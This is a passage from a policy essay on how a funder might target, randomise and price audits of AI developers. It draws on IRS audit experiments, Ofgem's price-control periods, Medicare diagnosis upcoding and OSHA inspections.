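| Weighted lottery, version 2 | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The third column shows how far the estimates were from the truth on average, and the fourth shows how much they varied between runs. The differences in tax recovered among the last four rules are small enough to be due to chance.

Auditing only the taxpayers with the highest predicted underpayment recovered over three times as much tax as random audits, but the resulting estimate of average underpayment was off by 16%. Choosing about a tenth of the audits at random cut that error by more than half and recovered about 5% less tax. The Gujarat inspections implied a similar loss, about 7%, for the same share of random checks.

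The weighted lottery sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment, gives the riskier groups a higher chance of selection, and draws at random within each group. Because every return has a known chance of selection, the IRS can correct the estimate with the same weighting that evaluators can use after adaptive tests.

Henderson and colleagues prefer the weighted lottery because public agencies often need estimates with no systematic error, and only a few methods can guarantee that. But the lottery's individual estimates were quite unreliable. Counting both systematic and random error, its typical estimate was off by about 31% in version 1 and 25% in version 2, compared with 10% for the rule with a random share. A funder that needed the best available figure for next year's budget would probably choose the rule with a random share. One that had to defend its figures over many years might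 choose the lottery, because averaging over several years reduces random error but not systematic error.

Another set of rules gave extra weight to returns whose predictions were uncertain, to learn more from them. These rules selected more high earners for audit than simply choosing the highest predictions did, but recovered no more money. This is probably because predictions were less accurate for high earners, so the rules kept selecting returns that were hard to predict but no more profitable to audit. An AI funder that gave extra weight to uncertainty could likewise keep funding audits of whichever developer was hardest to measure.

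The experiment replayed old audits, so taxpayers could not react to the new rules. It also treated each audit's result as correct, although audits may miss some underpayment by people with high incomes. These problems are at least as serious in AI, where developers can react within months and evaluators often miss faults.

How an agency measures success also affects what it audits. Conversable Economist argues that the IRS gives too much weight to whether wrongdoing will be easy to prove, and so audits many people on low incomes whose errors show up in computer checks. If nine out of ten audits of very rich people found nothing and the tenth recovered $500,000, the agency would look unsuccessful when judged by its rate of proven cases. An AI evaluator that measured success by confirmed failures could similarly favor tests for minor, easily demonstrated ones.

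### How long should a price last?

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has changed how long it fixes the revenue of companies that run electricity and gas networks. It introduced eight-year price controls in 2013 and later proposed a return to five years (Utility Week, *Ofgem proposes to drop control period from eight to five years*). Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework* (2018) confirmed five years as the default.

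The decision appears there under the heading "Responding to how networks are used", which suggests Ofgem worried about fixing terms for too long while demand on the networks was changing. According to Current News' *RIIO-2 as we stand*, Ofgem also said stakeholders had "overwhelmingly supported" the shorter period.

The new price control length applied to gas networks and electricity transmission from April 2021. Local electricity distribution followed two years later, according to Ofgem's *Tougher framework for electricity distribution price control*.

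In the earlier example of regulatory lag, a new method took two and a half years to pay for itself. A company would therefore gain by looking for such a method only in the first five and a half years of an eight-year price, or the first two and a half years of a five-year price. But the shorter period lets the regulator correct a bad price three years sooner.

Besides shortening the price control to five years, Ofgem allowed for changes within it. Its *RIIO-2 Final Determinations* set out £30bn of investment and a way to add at least another £10bn during the five years as needs became clearer. The company that balances the electricity system got a two-year business plan within its five-year control, and Ofgem (2020) said that experience from those two years would inform decisions from April 2023.

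An AI funder could keep prices stable and let quantities vary, as Ofgem does, but it couldn't pay for increases in the same way. Ofgem can let network companies recover the extra money from customers, whereas a funder with £10m would have to hold some of it back. Holding back a quarter, the same proportion as Ofgem's £10bn out of £40bn, would set aside £2.5m, a little more than the £2m reserve in the earlier example.

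Ofgem's record is much better evidence of how a regulator thinks about the length of a price control than of which length works best. Ofgem introduced the shorter controls together with other changes. Its *Tougher set of price controls move a step closer* describes a package intended to lower companies' returns and save consumers more than £5bn, so a later fall in prices or profits would not show what the shorter period had achieved. Electricity distribution switched two years later, which allows a possible comparison, but distribution companies differ from the others in many ways besides the length of their price control.

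### When hospitals relabel their patients

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, reprices much more often. It pays hospitals a set amount per admission, depending on the patient's diagnosis group, and resets the groups' relative prices every year. If two groups need similar care but Medicare pays more for one, a hospital gains by recording more patients in that group.

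Leemore Dafny's *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005) studies a 1988 reform that caused large price changes for 43% of Medicare admissions. Many diagnoses came in pairs, with a higher price for patients who had complications or were over 69. The reform removed age as a reason for the higher price, and the gap between the two prices grew. Dafny compared pairs where the gap grew a lot with pairs where it grew less.

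Hospitals responded to the higher prices mainly by recording patients under the better-paid codes, especially where the gap in payment had grown most. For-profit hospitals did this more than others. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the diagnoses whose prices rose most, or gave them more intensive or better care.

The main doubt is whether some of the new codes recorded genuine complications that hospitals had previously left out. Those complications could have been more common in the diagnoses where the gap grew most. The reform was also a single rule change, so it shows how hospitals reacted when relative prices moved, but not whether they would have behaved better if Medicare had reset its prices every five years.

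AI evaluation could have the same problem if a funder paid different prices for "standard" and "complex" red-team exercises. Suppose it buys ten standard exercises at £160,000 each and ten complex ones at £240,000 each, for a total of £4m. A review changes the prices to £140,000 and £260,000, which keeps the total at £4m for the same mix. If evaluators then relabel four standard exercises as complex, the funder pays £4.48m for the same testing, and its records show an increase in complex work that looks like an improvement.

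A fixed limit of ten complex exercises would prevent the overspending, though evaluators could still label easy exercises as complex to fill it. The funder could classify each exercise itself before work began, or have a second team check a random sample of the labels. The funder should also avoid price categories that only the evaluator can tell apart.

### Applying these records to AI

The American regulators had far more data than an AI funder will. Johnson and colleagues used 16,141 cases. A funder that recorded one result per year for each of developers A, B and C would need more than 5,000 years to collect that many, and the developers would change within two years. The funder therefore can't use machine learning to choose which developer to audit, although it may help to choose among thousands of automated tests.

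OSHA's inspectors can also arrive unannounced and begin a process that leads to fines, while an AI developer whose cooperation is voluntary can refuse access. Part of the effect of OSHA's inspections may still carry over to AI audits, because inspectors also discuss hazards with managers and advise them on their safety systems, and an AI developer might accept similar advice voluntarily. But the OSHA study doesn't separate the effect of advice from the effect of fines.

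The workplace and tax records both support sending most checks where the expected harm or loss is greatest, and both suggest that a simple rule can achieve most of the gain from targeting. For an AI funder, that means estimating the harm at stake from several kinds of evidence over more than one release, and being wary of a single alarming score. The records offer much less support for building a complicated formula to divide £10m among three companies.

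These records also strongly support keeping some checks random. OSHA's lottery let researchers measure whether inspections worked, and random tax audits revealed errors in estimates based only on suspicious returns. Based on the tax results, a modest random share costs about a twentieth of the money recovered. In AI, regulators should mostly choose tests and records at random within each developer, since a lottery among only three developers would provide little information.

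The records conflict on whether the threat of inspection changes behaviour. OSHA's uninspected workplaces showed no reaction, while the EPA's system seems to work largely because plants fear the consequences of offending again. The most plausible explanation is that plants the EPA has just fined know they face closer scrutiny, whereas factories just above OSHA's cutoff did not know they faced it. If so, an AI funder that plans to escalate audits after a false claim should tell developers in advance.

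Neither the Gujarat study nor the American one compares an inspector's judgement with a good statistical model for choosing targets. In Gujarat, inspections that officials chose did much more good than random ones. In the United States, a statistical model did much better than OSHA's rule, but that rule left inspectors little choice. With only three developers, the funder will have to use judgement, and can best protect itself by writing down its reasons before the results arrive.

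The two pricing cases support different review lengths. Ofgem judged eight years too long when needs were changing, which is an argument for shorter periods in AI, where needs change faster. Medicare's experience suggests that each change in relative prices gives suppliers a new reason to relabel their work, which is an argument for changing prices less often. Both concerns fit the earlier suggestion to review the split among developers every few months and prices only every few years. If costs change so much that a price must be revised sooner, that is when the labels need the closest checking.
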